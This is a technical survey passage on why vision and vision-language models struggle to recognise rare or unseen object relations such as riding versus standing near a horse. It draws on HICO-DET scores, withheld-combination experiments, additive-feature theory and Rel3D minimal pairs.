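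Tang and colleagues correct a network's predictions by subtracting what it would guess without seeing the two objects' appearance. For a picture of a dog standing on a surfboard, the trained network first scores the possible predicates, such as "standing on", in the normal way. It then scores them again with the visual features of the dog and the surfboard replaced by the average features of the training set, while the names "dog" and "surfboard" and the surrounding scene stay the same. The final score for each predicate is the first score minus the second.

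In a made-up example, "on" might score 6 in the first run and "standing on" 4, so the network would normally answer "on". In the second run, "on" might still score 5, because it is so common for this pair, while "standing on" drops to 1. Subtracting the second scores from the first leaves 1 for "on" and 3 for "standing on", so the answer changes to "standing on". The subtraction gives more weight to the dog's straight legs, which are evidence for standing.

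The subtraction raised mean recall from 15.8 to 29.1 for Tang and colleagues' own copy of the network. For one picture, the original network predicted that a girl was holding a kite she wasn't touching. After the subtraction, it predicted that she was looking at the kite. Ordinary recall fell, mostly because the network now gave specific predicates such as "standing on" where the annotators had written "on".

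The subtraction involves no new pictures or further training, so the network's features must already have contained evidence about the less common predicates, but the prior outweighed it. On unseen combinations, however, recall rose only from 14.5 to 18.2, so the prior seems to explain only a small part of the failure there.

Removing the prior altogether can also do harm, because a model can use it to rule out many wrong answers, such as a person eating a book. Tang and colleagues tried giving rare predicates more weight during training, a standard remedy for unbalanced data. Mean recall rose to 21.9, but recall on unseen combinations fell to 0.9. They concluded that the reweighting had destroyed both the useful and the harmful parts of the prior.

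### Rare categories in HICO-DET

If missing examples were still a major cause of errors, current detectors should do worse on rare triples than on common ones. This can be checked on HICO-DET, where 138 of the 600 categories have fewer than ten training examples. Cai and colleagues report separate scores for these rare categories and for the other 462. The first four detectors in this table were trained on HICO-DET's training photographs. The last two rows show general-purpose vision-language models used without further training: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which answered directly, and Cai and colleagues' own system, HarnessHOI, which prompts the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B with a series of questions.

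| System | Rare | Common | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPIC (2021) | 23.92 | 31.69 | −7.77 |
| GEN-VLKT (2022) | 31.18 | 36.08 | −4.90 |
| PViC (2023) | 44.61 | 44.24 | +0.37 |
| LINK (2026) | 53.63 | 47.60 | +6.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, frozen | 29.62 | 18.05 | +11.57 |
| HarnessHOI, frozen (2026) | 41.63 | 30.68 | +10.95 |

In 2021 rare categories scored nearly 8 points lower than common ones, but in 2026 LINK scores 6 points higher on the rare ones. The detector of Sun, Liao and Ding also scores higher on rare categories (47.71) than on common ones (44.25), although HOIBlender still does slightly worse on the rare ones.

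HICO-DET's training counts can't have affected the frozen models, yet these models score about 11 points higher on the rare categories. Those categories must be easier for some other reason, perhaps because their photographs are more distinctive. Detectors' results on rare triples therefore may not show that they now assemble such triples from their parts without difficulty.

The frozen models therefore provide a better baseline than zero. If the rare categories are about 11 points easier to begin with, LINK's lead of 6 points means that scarcity still lowers its score on them by about 5. By the same calculation, scarcity lowered QPIC's score by about 19 points in 2021. The estimate is rough, since trained and frozen models may fail on different photographs, but it suggests that the effect of scarcity has shrunk a great deal and not quite vanished.

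### Withheld combinations, objects and verbs

A stricter test removes some verb-object combinations from the training labels altogether. Researchers use four standard versions of this test for HICO-DET. The first two each withhold 120 combinations whose verb and object still appear in other combinations, with one version removing rare combinations first and the other removing common ones first. The third withholds all 100 combinations that involve certain objects, and the fourth withholds all 84 that involve certain verbs.

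Each cell in the next table gives the score on the withheld categories, then the score on the rest. DA-HOI, a 2026 detector, adapts a small generative vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to the task and takes its boxes from a separate object detector. HarnessHOI was not trained on HICO-DET, so the split does not affect its training, and its scores show how hard each group of categories is in itself.

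| Withheld | GEN-VLKT (2022) | DA-HOI (2026) | HarnessHOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations, rare first | 21.36 / 32.91 | 43.30 / 45.19 | 40.15 / 31.46 |
| Combinations, common first | 25.05 / 23.38 | 41.52 / 41.51 | 33.64 / 33.09 |
| Objects | 10.51 / 28.92 | 50.15 / 44.31 | 35.45 / 32.75 |
| Verbs | 20.96 / 30.23 | 36.88 / 45.66 | 33.87 / 33.09 |

The second row gives the fairest comparison for unseen combinations, because HarnessHOI's scores show that they are about as hard as the seen ones. DA-HOI does equally well on both groups in that row. In the first row, the withheld combinations are easier, by almost 9 points for HarnessHOI, yet DA-HOI scores slightly lower on them than on the combinations it trained on. Withholding them therefore seems to lower DA-HOI's score on them, by perhaps 10 points.

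Withheld verbs are a clearer problem. DA-HOI scores almost 9 points lower on them than on verbs seen in training, and LINK, which uses features from CLIP, scores 11 points lower (27.22 against 38.36), although HarnessHOI scores about the same on both. DA-HOI scores no lower on withheld objects, whereas GEN-VLKT scored only 10.51 on them. A current detector can evidently make up for missing object labels with what its components learned elsewhere, but it does so less well for missing verb labels.

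### Whether web pretraining has filled the gaps

A combination withheld from HICO-DET's labels may still appear in the data used to pretrain a detector's components. HICO-DET's objects are everyday things, and its photographs came mostly from Flickr. A web collection of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures almost certainly includes people riding horses, even if researchers later withhold that combination from the labels. DA-HOI's score of 41.52 on withheld common combinations could therefore come from combining familiar parts, from pretraining on the whole combinations, or from both.

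To tell these apart, researchers have to search the pretraining data itself. Ma, Hong and colleagues (2023) did this in *CREPE* for three public collections of captioned images. A parsing program split the captions into single concepts, such as "dog" or "hugs", and compounds, such as "black dog" or "man hugs child". The team then sorted captions from Visual Genome into groups. In the "seen compounds" group, every compound in a caption also occurs in the pretraining captions. In the "unseen compounds" group, all the single concepts occur there but at least one compound does not.

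The models, all contrastive, had to pick the true caption for an image from a list that included hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ only slightly from the true one. A hard negative for "a grill on top of the porch" might be "a grill underneath the porch".

Models trained on the two smaller collections, of about 12 and 15 million images, chose the true caption 1 to 5 points less often when a compound was unseen. The drop was larger for models trained on LAION-400M and reached 7.9 points for one of them. When every wrong caption differed from the true one by a single word, the drop reached 9.4 points. Ma and colleagues warn against concluding that the smaller collections made models better at recombination, because models trained on them scored much lower overall, so their scores had less room to fall. People chose correctly every time in both groups.

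A drop of less than 10 points is much smaller than the fall from 47.87 to 8.45 in Lu and colleagues' model, though the tasks are very different. The CREPE figure also mixes relations with attributes such as colour. The test measures the effect of compounds missing from the captions, but those compounds may still appear in the pictures. For example, someone who posts a photograph of a person leading a horse may write only "Sunday at the stables".

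Qu and Xie studied a continuous version of the same question by calculating how much more often two words occur together in LAION-400M's captions than chance would predict. If "broom" were in 1 of every 1,000 captions and "kitchen" in 1 of every 100, they would occur together by chance in 1 of every 100,000. If they occurred together in 1 of every 10,000, the ratio would be 10. The logarithm of this ratio, called pointwise mutual information, accounts for how common each word is, so a pair doesn't score low just because its words are rare.

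They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and had a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M name the object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs that were least associated in the captions than for the 5% that were most associated. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger models, at 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and 13.4 for the largest.

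Qu and Xie judged their generated images realistic even for unusual pairs, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because the image generator drew those pairs badly. They also repeated the test with real photographs, pasting a small picture of a second object at a random place in ImageNet photographs, and the gap was still 10 points. Further training on such pasted pictures cut it to 1 point but made almost no difference on the generated images, so the model had not learned to handle unusual pairs in general.

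These experiments tested object naming, which is supposed to be easier than recognising relations. If an unusual companion makes a broom harder to recognise, an unusual relation between the two is probably harder to recognise too. Lovering and Pavlick found a similar dependence for whole triples, although in an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, rather than a recognition model. The generator correctly drew 18 of the 26 triples that had more than 100 examples in the captions they counted and whose reversed form had none. It seldom succeeded with triples that had no examples themselves, such as a ball chasing a dog.

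Web pretraining has probably exposed models to most of HICO-DET's everyday triples, but to few examples of the much longer list of unusual triples. It is harder to tell how far this holds for the strongest models of 2026, because counting triples requires public training data. These studies therefore mostly used models trained on LAION, which are older and smaller.

Qu and Xie found the same dependence in LLaVA-1.5, a generative vision-language model built on CLIP. It answered questions about pictures more accurately when the words in the question and answer were more strongly associated. On yes-or-no questions, it tended to answer "Yes" when the words often occur together, whatever the picture showed. Asked whether a person is riding a horse, a model with this bias would be right about most photographs of people with horses but wrong when the person is leading the horse.

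## Experiments that withhold combinations during training

Models do worse on combinations that are rare in web data, but this correlation can't show that rarity is the cause. A combination that people seldom photograph may also be harder to recognise, for example because one object hides much of the other. Researchers therefore choose which combinations to train a model on, withhold the rest, and compare its accuracy on the two groups.

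### Two properties of one object

Uselis and colleagues withheld combinations of two simple properties, such as the shape and colour of a single object. If each property has n possible values, there are n² combinations. The network trains on only k combinations for each value, n × k in all, and is tested on the other n × (n − k). With ten digits, ten colours and k = 2, it trains on 20 combinations and is tested on the other 80.

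The training combinations form a cycle. Shape 1 appears in colours 1 and 2, shape 2 in colours 2 and 3, and so on, with the last shape appearing in the last colour and colour 1. Every shape and colour is therefore equally common in training, and only the combinations in the test are new.

The pictures came from five collections: handwritten digits in different colours, hearts of different sizes and orientations, abstract outlines, simple 3D objects, and computer-drawn animals against different backgrounds. Other features, such as position, varied freely. Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch to name both properties. For each training run, they kept the version that did best on the test combinations, which gave the network an advantage.

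With n = 3 and k = 2, the network trained on six of the nine combinations and was almost always right about new pictures of those six. On the other three, its accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78 points to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A co-occurrence prior would have this effect. Each colour appears with two of the three digits in training and only with the third in the test, so a network that uses colour as a clue rules out the right answer.

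Accuracy fell much less for some properties, by only 3 points for the orientation of the abstract outlines and by 17 for the colour of the 3D objects. In every collection, accuracy held up fairly well for at least one property, which fits the idea that the network learns the easier property and uses it to guess the other.

### More images or more combinations

To test whether more data would help, Uselis and colleagues set n = 3 and k = 1 and quadrupled the number of training pictures, up to 30,000 for some collections and 120,000 for others. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on seen ones.

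That result is less informative than it looks, because with k = 1 every digit has its own colour. A network that names digits by colour alone therefore makes no mistakes in training, however many pictures there are. The researchers also tried k = 2 with photographs of real objects, which is a better test because colour no longer determines shape. Extra photographs of the same combinations did not help there either.

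Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones. With 60,000 training pictures of coloured digits, accuracy was 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of the ten colours and 95.1% when it appeared in eight, even though the second training set had half as many pictures of each combination (750 instead of 1,500).

Accuracy also rose with n, the number of values, when the total number of pictures stayed the same and k was n − 1. This may be because each colour then rules out only one digit among many, so it is a weak clue. But accuracy also rose with n when k stayed fixed, even though colour then becomes a stronger clue, narrowing the choice to a smaller share of the digits. Having to distinguish more values therefore seems to help in itself.

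Changing the type of network made no consistent difference. A Vision Transformer did better than ResNet-50 on the digits when each appeared in four colours (71.0% against 66.0%), but worse on the abstract outlines when only one combination per value was missing (66.0% against 80.1%).

### Predicting the features of an unseen combination

Uselis and colleagues also examined the networks' features. When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, even a linear probe fitted on examples of every combination could not reliably identify both properties. Between 25% and 75%, the probe was about 100% accurate, but the network itself was only 60% to 80% accurate on unseen combinations. The features contained the necessary information, but the network's output layer could not reliably use it for new combinations. Above 75%, the network was more than 90% accurate on most of the collections,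 and its features were close to additive.

In an additive representation, every value has its own vector, and the embedding of a picture is the sum of the vectors for its values. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, and a red square is at (5, 2), a red circle at (6, 5) and a blue square at (2, 3). Changing the red square to a red circle adds (1, 3). Since that change is the same for every colour, a blue circle must be at (2, 3) + (1, 3) = (3, 6), even if no training picture shows one. In other words:

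blue circle = red circle + blue square − red square

The same calculation works in the cyclic pattern. Shape 1 appears in colour 2, and shape 2 appears in colours 2 and 3. Subtracting shape 2 in colour 2 from shape 1 in colour 2, then adding shape 2 in colour 3, gives shape 1 in colour 3. Longer chains of these steps connect every shape to every colour. Uselis and colleagues prove that k = 2 is therefore enough to train a linear classifier that names every unseen combination correctly. With 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, 120 combinations would determine the other 3,480.

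The proof treats the combinations as 2n equations for 2n unknown vectors, but one equation follows from the others. One could therefore add a fixed vector to all the shape vectors and subtract it from all the colour vectors. This doesn't matter, because every sum stays the same.

The theorem needs several conditions:

- The features must be exactly additive, including for the combinations that training leaves out.
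- The vectors must be independent enough that no value looks like a mixture of others. Ten sizes whose vectors all lie along one line would break this condition.
- Every training combination needs the same number of pictures, with the same mix of positions and other variations, so that these average out.
- The combinations must be linked. If squares and circles appear only in red and blue, and triangles and stars only in green and yellow, every value has two combinations, but no chain leads from squares to green.

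The theorem applies to a classifier trained on features that are already additive. It does not imply that training a network on two combinations per value will make its features additive. In these experiments, the features became additive only after the network was trained on most of the combinations.

### What pretrained networks have learned

Networks trained on large collections might already have additive features. Uselis and colleagues tested four: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP, and two versions of DINO, a method that trains a network on images without labels or captions. They calculated each value's vector from two combinations, as in the theorem, and used the vectors to classify the remaining combinations.

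No network was right every time. In every collection, the best network exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property. CLIP did best on colour, and the newer DINO network did best on shape, size and orientation.

The researchers also trained probes on some of the combinations and tested them on the others. The table gives the accuracy on unseen combinations of the abstract outlines, first for a linear probe and then for a small neural network probe.

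| Pretrained network | Trained on 25% of combinations | Trained on 93% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 59 / 55 | 79 / 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60 / 67 | 80 / 92 |
| Large Vision Transformer, DINO | 68 / 70 | 86 / 95 |
| Large Vision Transformer, CLIP | 61 / 64 | 76 / 84 |

Pretraining helped, since all four did better than a network trained from scratch, but it didn't remove the need for varied combinations.

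Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) later proved a result in the opposite direction, for properties with two values each, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They consider classifiers trained in the usual way on different selections of combinations. If all of these classifiers recognise every combination with the same confidence, the features must be additive, and the change for one property must be at right angles to the change for another. In the example above, changing square to circle adds (1, 3) and changing red to blue adds (−3, 1), which are at right angles.

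Current networks meet this condition only partly. In CLIP, DINO and a similar model called SigLIP, sums of value vectors accounted for about 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant features. Networks with more additive features also recognised more unseen combinations, but this correlation can't show that additivity was the reason.

A list of properties leaves out which property belongs to which object and how the objects are arranged, a limitation acknowledged in the 2026 paper. A red cube beside a blue sphere has the same list as a blue cube beside a red sphere.

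### Held-out arrangements of simple shapes

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested objects and relations separately in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, using computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders. CLIP chose from five captions for each picture, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Without extra training, CLIP chose the right caption for 92.39% of the test pictures with a single object, such as a red cube. When a picture contained two objects and the wrong captions included the same colours and shapes in the wrong pairings, its accuracy fell to 31.40%.

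In the pictures used to test relations, one shape was to the left or right of another, or in front of or behind it. The researchers kept every picture of a cylinder in front of a cube out of the training set and tested CLIP on those pictures. Each had one true caption, either "cylinder in front of cube" or "cube behind cylinder", and four wrong ones. Two of the wrong captions reversed the arrangement, and the other two named a shape that wasn't there. CLIP scored 0.00% on these pictures, both before and after further training on the other arrangements. After that training, it was right on about half of the pictures showing arrangements it had been trained on.

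A score of zero is worse than guessing, but CLIP could get it by choosing the same wrong phrase every time. Before further training, it always chose captions with the right shapes, and exactly half its errors reversed the shapes while the other half reversed the relation. Always choosing "cylinder behind cube", for example, would produce this split, because that phrase reverses the relation when the true caption is "cylinder in front of cube" and reverses the shapes when it is "cube behind cylinder". All the test pictures show the same arrangement, so choosing one phrase every time could produce 0% as easily as 100%.

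The zero after further training probably has a different cause. Lewis and colleagues trained the model with wrong captions as well as right ones. For a training picture of a cube in front of a cylinder, the wrong captions included "cylinder in front of cube" and "cube behind cylinder". These are the two correct captions in the test, but the model had learned to reject them. Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues suggest in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) that this training made the overfitting worse.

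Lewis and colleagues also tried text models that add up the vectors for a caption's words. Such a model can't distinguish "cylinder in front of cube" from "cube in front of cylinder". It scored 25.47% on the withheld arrangement, better than CLIP, because it could not learn to reject either order.

### CLIP and a classifier made from an image generator

Pearson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fourth shape, the cone, and trained only on correct captions. They kept left and right but dropped front and behind, which even people often found hard to judge.

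They compared CLIP with two other kinds of model. ViLT processes image patches and caption words together in one network. Diffusion Classifier classifies pictures with an image generator, Stable Diffusion. It adds random noise to a picture, has the generator predict the noise using each caption in turn, and chooses the caption that gives the most accurate prediction. A generator has to put objects in particular places, so it might represent arrangements better than CLIP does.

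The table shows accuracy at choosing the correct caption from five after further training. In the colour test, some of the wrong captions had the picture's colours and shapes in the wrong pairings. In the left-right test, some were the correct caption with the relation or the shapes reversed.

| Model | Colours, trained combinations | Colours, withheld | Left-right, trained combinations | Left-right, withheld |
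|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.40 | 23.38 | 72.22 | 34.75 |
| ViLT | 99.86 | 83.46 | 22.53 | 25.50 |
| Diffusion Classifier | 51.86 | 72.97 | 34.72 | 38.25 |

A model that recognised both shapes but guessed their arrangement would choose among three captions and be right about 33% of the time. None of the models did much better than that on withheld arrangements.

Only CLIP's results suggest that missing combinations caused the failure. It learned the trained arrangements fairly well, but its accuracy fell by more than half on the withheld ones. This is uncertain, because its accuracy on withheld arrangements varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 16 points). The other two models did no better on trained arrangements than on withheld ones, so withholding can't explain their failure.

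ViLT's results show that success with colours need not carry over to relations. It assigned colours to the right objects in 83.46% of the withheld cases but was close to guessing on left and right. The difference in training data may have contributed to this gap, since the colour test had 7,440 training pictures and the left-right test only 440.

The models did much better with easier wrong captions. When Pearson and colleagues offered three captions, all from the withheld group, CLIP was right 94.08% of the time and Diffusion Classifier 87.18%. These wrong captions often named different shapes, so a model could reject them without judging the arrangement.

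The researchers also asked the retrained generator to draw pictures. When the prompt described a cylinder and a cone, it drew the cylinder on the left whether the prompt contained the word "left" or "right". Its training pictures had shown the cylinder only to the left of the cone.

### When models do learn left and right

Abbaszadeh, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of pictures in *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization*, but with an easier choice, between the true caption and the same caption with "left" and "right" swapped. A version of CLIP with a retrained text network chose correctly 75.94% of the time on trained arrangements and 50.00% on withheld ones, the same as guessing.

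Their own system learned the shapes from pictures of single objects, then kept those representations fixed while it learned "left" and "right". It used simulated quantum circuits with 426 adjustable numbers. It reached 72.32% accuracy on withheld arrangements when the researchers represented each image by joining the average CLIP features of its two shapes, so the system didn't have to find the shapes itself. When it used CLIP's features of the actual pictures, accuracy fell to 55.33%. Learning objects before relations may help, but most of the improvement depended on having the objects already separated.

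A simple experiment shows that contrastive training can teach a relation that generalises to new pairs of objects. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small versions of CLIP on images that were strips of ten pixels. Each object was a single pixel, and the captions had the form "3 is on the left of 7". In a typical run, 15 kinds of object appeared in pairs during training and five others appeared only alone. The models were then tested on pairs made from those five.

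Increasing the number of kinds of object led to high accuracy on unseen pairs, while increasing the number of positions for each pair made little difference. In a version with four-by-four images and 20 kinds of object, the model chose the right caption for 98% of images of unseen pairs. As with digits and colours, a greater variety of things to recognise helped more than extra pictures of the same combinations. Pearson and colleagues used only four shapes, which may partly explain their poor results.

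Yamamoto and colleagues' captions also made order more useful for their models to learn than web captions make it for CLIP. They covered pairs drawn from 15 kinds of object, with ten images of each ordered pair, so a random batch of 50 has about a one in five chance of containing the reverse of any given caption. Random batches of web captions seldom contain captions that similar.

The models learned to give more weight to whichever object was further right, or further left, regardless of what it was. When the researchers removed this effect of position, accuracy fell to about 50%. The models could still identify which objects were present but not which was on the left.

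Relations may need more than additive features, because being on the left is a comparison between two positions rather than a property of one object. In images with three objects, the middle one is to the right of one object and to the left of another, so a single label such as "left object" no longer works. The models' method of comparing positions still worked on these images.

### From coloured shapes to riding

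These results apply only partly to riding. Painting a cube red doesn't change its outline or the sphere beside it. Moving the cube to the other side of the sphere changes the relation but leaves both objects looking much the same. Riding, however, changes how both the rider and the thing ridden look, because it affects their postures and each partly hides the other.

If predicate and object features were additive, a model could compute the features for leading a camel by adding those for leading a horse to those for riding a camel, then subtracting those for riding a horse. This might nearly work, because people ride and lead the two animals in similar ways. It would probably work less well for a bicycle, since cyclists have a different posture and people walking a bicycle hold it by the handlebars. The more a predicate's appearance depends on the object, the less a model can learn about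 one combination from others.

Addition also loses the roles, because the sum of the vectors for a girl, a boy and pushing is the same whoever is pushing. A model could use different vectors for a boy who pushes and a boy who gets pushed, but it would then have to learn about boys separately in each role.

In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 79,000 videos of people handling objects. The videos include 161 verbs and 248 objects, but only 12.8% of the possible verb-object pairs. The researchers first took ten verbs and ten objects and trained a network from scratch with all 100 pairs equally represented. The network still learned the objects faster and more accurately than the verbs.

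They then trained a model based on CLIP on videos in which each verb nearly always occurred with one particular object. On pairs that broke this pattern, the model still recognised the objects well, but its accuracy on verbs fell below chance. As with the digits, a clue that worked in training led to the wrong answer in the test.

Accuracy fell less with the full set of training videos. C2C, an earlier system that Ahn and colleagues tested with CLIP, named both verb and object correctly in 46.31% of videos of pairs seen in training and 30.08% of videos of withheld pairs. Accuracy on verbs alone fell from 63.60% to 54.36%, and on objects alone from 67.72% to 56.10%. Unfamiliar pairs therefore made the object harder to recognise too, unless the videos of withheld pairs were harder for other reasons.

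Verbs in these videos are harder to recognise than riding in that they can depend on the order of the frames. A single photograph usually shows whether someone is riding, but opening and closing a drawer can produce the same frames in opposite order. C2C produced very similar verb features for a video and its reverse, with a cosine similarity of 0.92.

Ahn and colleagues tried to correct both problems during training. They pasted objects from other videos into the moving parts of a scene to create missing pairs, lowered the scores of common pairs, and penalised the model if its verb features stayed the same when the frames were reversed. Accuracy on withheld pairs rose from 30.08% to 33.90%, and the gap between trained and withheld pairs narrowed from 16 points to 11. With InternVideo2, a model pretrained on video, the gap narrowed from 12 points to 6.

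## Image pairs in which a small gap decides the action

A model trained on thousands of examples of people riding horses and standing near them can still confuse the two, because some of the images are almost identical. When someone vaults onto a horse, a photograph taken just before they land differs from one taken just after mainly by a narrow gap between the person and the saddle.

### Support, contact and posture

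A person rides a horse when the horse carries the person's weight. A photograph doesn't show weight directly, so viewers infer it from contact (a seat on the saddle, feet in the stirrups), from posture (a leg on each side) and from the lack of any other support. If someone labels each frame in a film of a person mounting a horse as "riding" or "not riding", the label has to change at some point, and the frames on either side of the change look nearly the same.

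Riding requires the horse to carry the person's weight, so contact alone is not enough. Someone leaning on a horse's shoulder or hugging its neck is still standing on the ground, even though their bounding boxes may overlap a lot. A rider can also be clear of the saddle, as when a jockey crouches over it and stands in the stirrups. Other actions, such as throwing, need no contact at the moment of the photograph. A ball that someone has just thrown is already in the air, while a picture of a ball still in the hand may equally show someone holding it.

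*RelationVGGT* (2026), a paper on finding related objects in 3D scenes, groups resting, hanging, leaning and mounting as "support-contact" relations and puts closeness in a separate family. The same preposition can describe both kinds of relation. Goyal, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rel3D* that a blanket over a bed touches it, but a painting over a bed does not.

### A gap of 20 pixels

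In a made-up example of how small such a gap can be for a network, a photograph of 640 by 640 pixels shows a person riding a horse. The horse's box is 360 pixels wide and runs vertically from 260 to 560 pixels below the top edge. The rider's box is 100 pixels wide, runs from 200 to 420, and overlaps the middle of the horse's box. In a second photograph, the person is 20 pixels higher and no longer touches the saddle.

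| | In the saddle | 20 pixels higher |
|---|---|---|
| Person's box, top to bottom | 200 to 420 | 180 to 400 |
| Area inside both boxes | 100 × 160 = 16,000 | 100 × 140 = 14,000 |
| Area that the two boxes cover together | 114,000 | 116,000 |
| First area divided by second | 0.14 | 0.12 |

If the horse measures 2 metres from hoof to ear, the gap is about 13 centimetres. This gap lowers the overlap from 0.14 to 0.12. If the person stays in the saddle and the horse lowers its head by 40 pixels, the horse's box becomes shorter and the overlap also falls to 0.12, so an overlap cut-off can't separate the two pictures.

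Many networks take smaller pictures as input. Goyal and colleagues, for example, shrank theirs to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size the gap is 20 × 224/640 = 7 pixels high. DINOv2, the newer version of the DINO method, cuts pictures into patches of 14 by 14 pixels (Bierling, Broere and colleagues, *DecoDINO*, 2025). The photograph becomes a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and the gap is half a patch high.

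Each patch enters the network as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, and a gap of half a patch changes many of them. But the same patches also contain bits of saddle, trousers and background, and whether the later layers keep the difference depends on training. Resizing would shrink a gap of only 2 pixels to 0.7 of a pixel and blend it into its surroundings.

Larger images help, but only up to a point. Dan (2026) notes in *CueClash* that each vector Qwen3-VL's language model receives from the image covers a 32-by-32-pixel cell. Even at full resolution, the 20-pixel gap would fill less than two thirds of a cell's height.

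### A person behind the horse

A photograph records the direction of each object from the camera but not its distance. An object's height in the picture is

h = f × H / Z

where H is its real height, Z is its distance from the camera, and f is a constant of the camera, here 900 pixels. The rider measures 1.47 metres from head to foot and is 6 metres away, which gives 900 × 1.47 / 6, or about 220 pixels. Someone 1.76 metres tall who stands 7.2 metres away also comes out at 900 × 1.76 / 7.2 = 220 pixels.

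If that person stands on a low bank behind the horse, a box around the whole body, including the legs hidden by the horse, can exactly match the rider's box. The overlap is 0.14 in both photographs, and the first HICO-DET detector's box map would be the same for both.

The pixels inside the boxes still differ. The rider's near leg covers part of the horse's flank, while the horse's body covers the legs of the person behind it. A model can use this to tell the pictures apart, but it has to detect which body hides the other from an area only a few patches wide.

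Dan measured how well the positions of two objects in a picture predict whether they touch. Dan used CueClash, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four to eight simple solids on a flat floor, paired with true and false statements. A program given exact pixel measurements of every object, such as its bounding box and visible area, judged 62% of the statements about touching correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When it also received each object's distance from the camera, it judged 96% correctly.

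Dan designed these scenes so that the simplest clue, whether the two objects meet in the picture, is wrong half the time. In scenes with randomly placed objects, that clue and three similar ones were right for 82% to 99% of the statements. Training on ordinary photographs therefore rewards a model for relying on such clues.

### Breaking a relation with the smallest possible move

Goyal and colleagues built their test from minimal pairs, which are two pictures that are alike except that a relation holds in only one of them. Paid workers first arranged two objects in an empty 3D room to make a relation true, such as "ball on cap". Workers then received a finished scene and had to make the relation false with as little movement as possible. They could only move one object along, or turn it around, one randomly chosen axis. If no change on that axis could make the relation false, they reported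 this and received another axis.

A program then drew both scenes of each pair from the same camera positions. Three other workers judged every picture, and the team kept only the pairs where most of them agreed with the original labels. This left 27,336 pictures with 30 predicates and 67 kinds of object. The model receives a picture, two boxes and a relation, and has to decide whether the relation holds.

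| What the model or person had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects and the predicate | 50.00 |
| The two boxes and the predicate | 74.14 |
| The picture and boxes (best of four image models) | 73.30 |
| True 3D positions, sizes and rotations | 81.24 |
| The same, expressed relative to each object's front and top | 85.03 |
| People looking at the picture | 94.25 |

The objects' names don't help here, because every triple is true in one picture of a pair and false in the other. The four image models scored between 72% and 73%, slightly below a program that had only the boxes. The pixels apparently added nothing, even though they should show whether the ball rests on the cap.

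The 3D numbers came straight from the scene files, so the results show how much perfect knowledge of depth and orientation would help. A program that had to estimate the numbers from a picture would do worse, and Goyal and colleagues call a direct comparison with the image models unfair. Even with perfect numbers, the program was 9 points less accurate than humans, partly because it treated every object as a block. For "ball under TV", this made it reject some places beneath the screen.

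Rel3D's scenes are less lifelike than photographs. About a fifth of the broken scenes look unnatural, for example because a chair hangs in the air, and a model could learn to use that as a clue. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of *Rel3D* (2020) also objected that each scene contains only two objects.

Models trained on the pairs did better than models trained on about four times as many unpaired pictures. With unpaired pictures, a network can rely on accidental clues such as background or lighting, but these don't help it tell apart the two pictures in a pair, because both share them.

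*Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations between Objects?* (Wen, Jayaraman and Gao, 2024) raised accuracy on Rel3D to 80.1%, compared with 74.4% in its own run of a model that used only the objects' bounding boxes. Its network, RelatiViT, is a Vision Transformer that receives three versions of each picture: the whole picture, one with only the first object visible and the rest blank, and one with only the second. The patches of all three exchange information in every layer, whereas earlier models extracted features for each object separately and combined them only at the end.

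Much of RelatiViT's success came from the objects' surroundings. Accuracy was still 79.2% in a version where the two objects' patches could not exchange information. It fell to 70.1% when the model also lost access to the whole picture. Shadows can reveal contact, and an object in between can show that two others are not next to each other.

Wen and colleagues suspect that many of the earlier models never learned to use the pixels because judging by box positions was easier. They also tested RelatiViT on photographs, after relabelling part of an existing dataset with strict definitions. It scored 80.0%, compared with 77.6% for boxes alone. Its clearest gains were on "behind" (from 71.3% to 78.1%) and "in front of" (from 71.0% to 79.8%). On "on" and "next to", the predicates closest to riding and standing nearby, the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

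### What object training rewards

Object labels are the same with and without the gap above the saddle, so training on them does little to make a network represent it. Random cropping gofurther by training the network to disregard position. At each training step, a program typically cuts a random region out of the photograph, rescales it and keeps the label. If it cuts a 560-pixel square from the 640-pixel photograph and shrinks it to 224 pixels, the horse can move by up to 80 × 224/560 = 32 pixels, more than two patches, depending on where the square lies. The gap is only 8 pixels high at that scale, so the network has to give the same answer when objects move by four times the size of the gap.

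DINOv2 has a similar training task without labels. Bierling and colleagues explain that one network must produce the same output for a crop of a picture as a second network produces for a different crop. Another task, in which the first network must predict the features of patches it can't see, works against this loss of detail.

Cropping moves the rider and the horse together, so it doesn't directly teach a network to ignore the distance between them. A feature that responds to a leg against a flank would still respond after cropping. But if each patch's features describe only that patch, their average is the same however the patches are arranged, so averaging removes relative positions as well as absolute ones. To preserve the gap, the network has to combine neighbouring patches before averaging, and training on object labels seldom rewards this.

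Some evidence fits this argument. In Wen and colleagues' test on photographs, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet labels scored 68.2% with a transformer added to compare the objects. A Vision Transformer pretrained without labels, by a method that includes predicting hidden patches, scored 76.2% with a simpler comparison. The two networks differ in both design and pretraining, so either could explain the gap. On Rel3D, the gap was only about one point.

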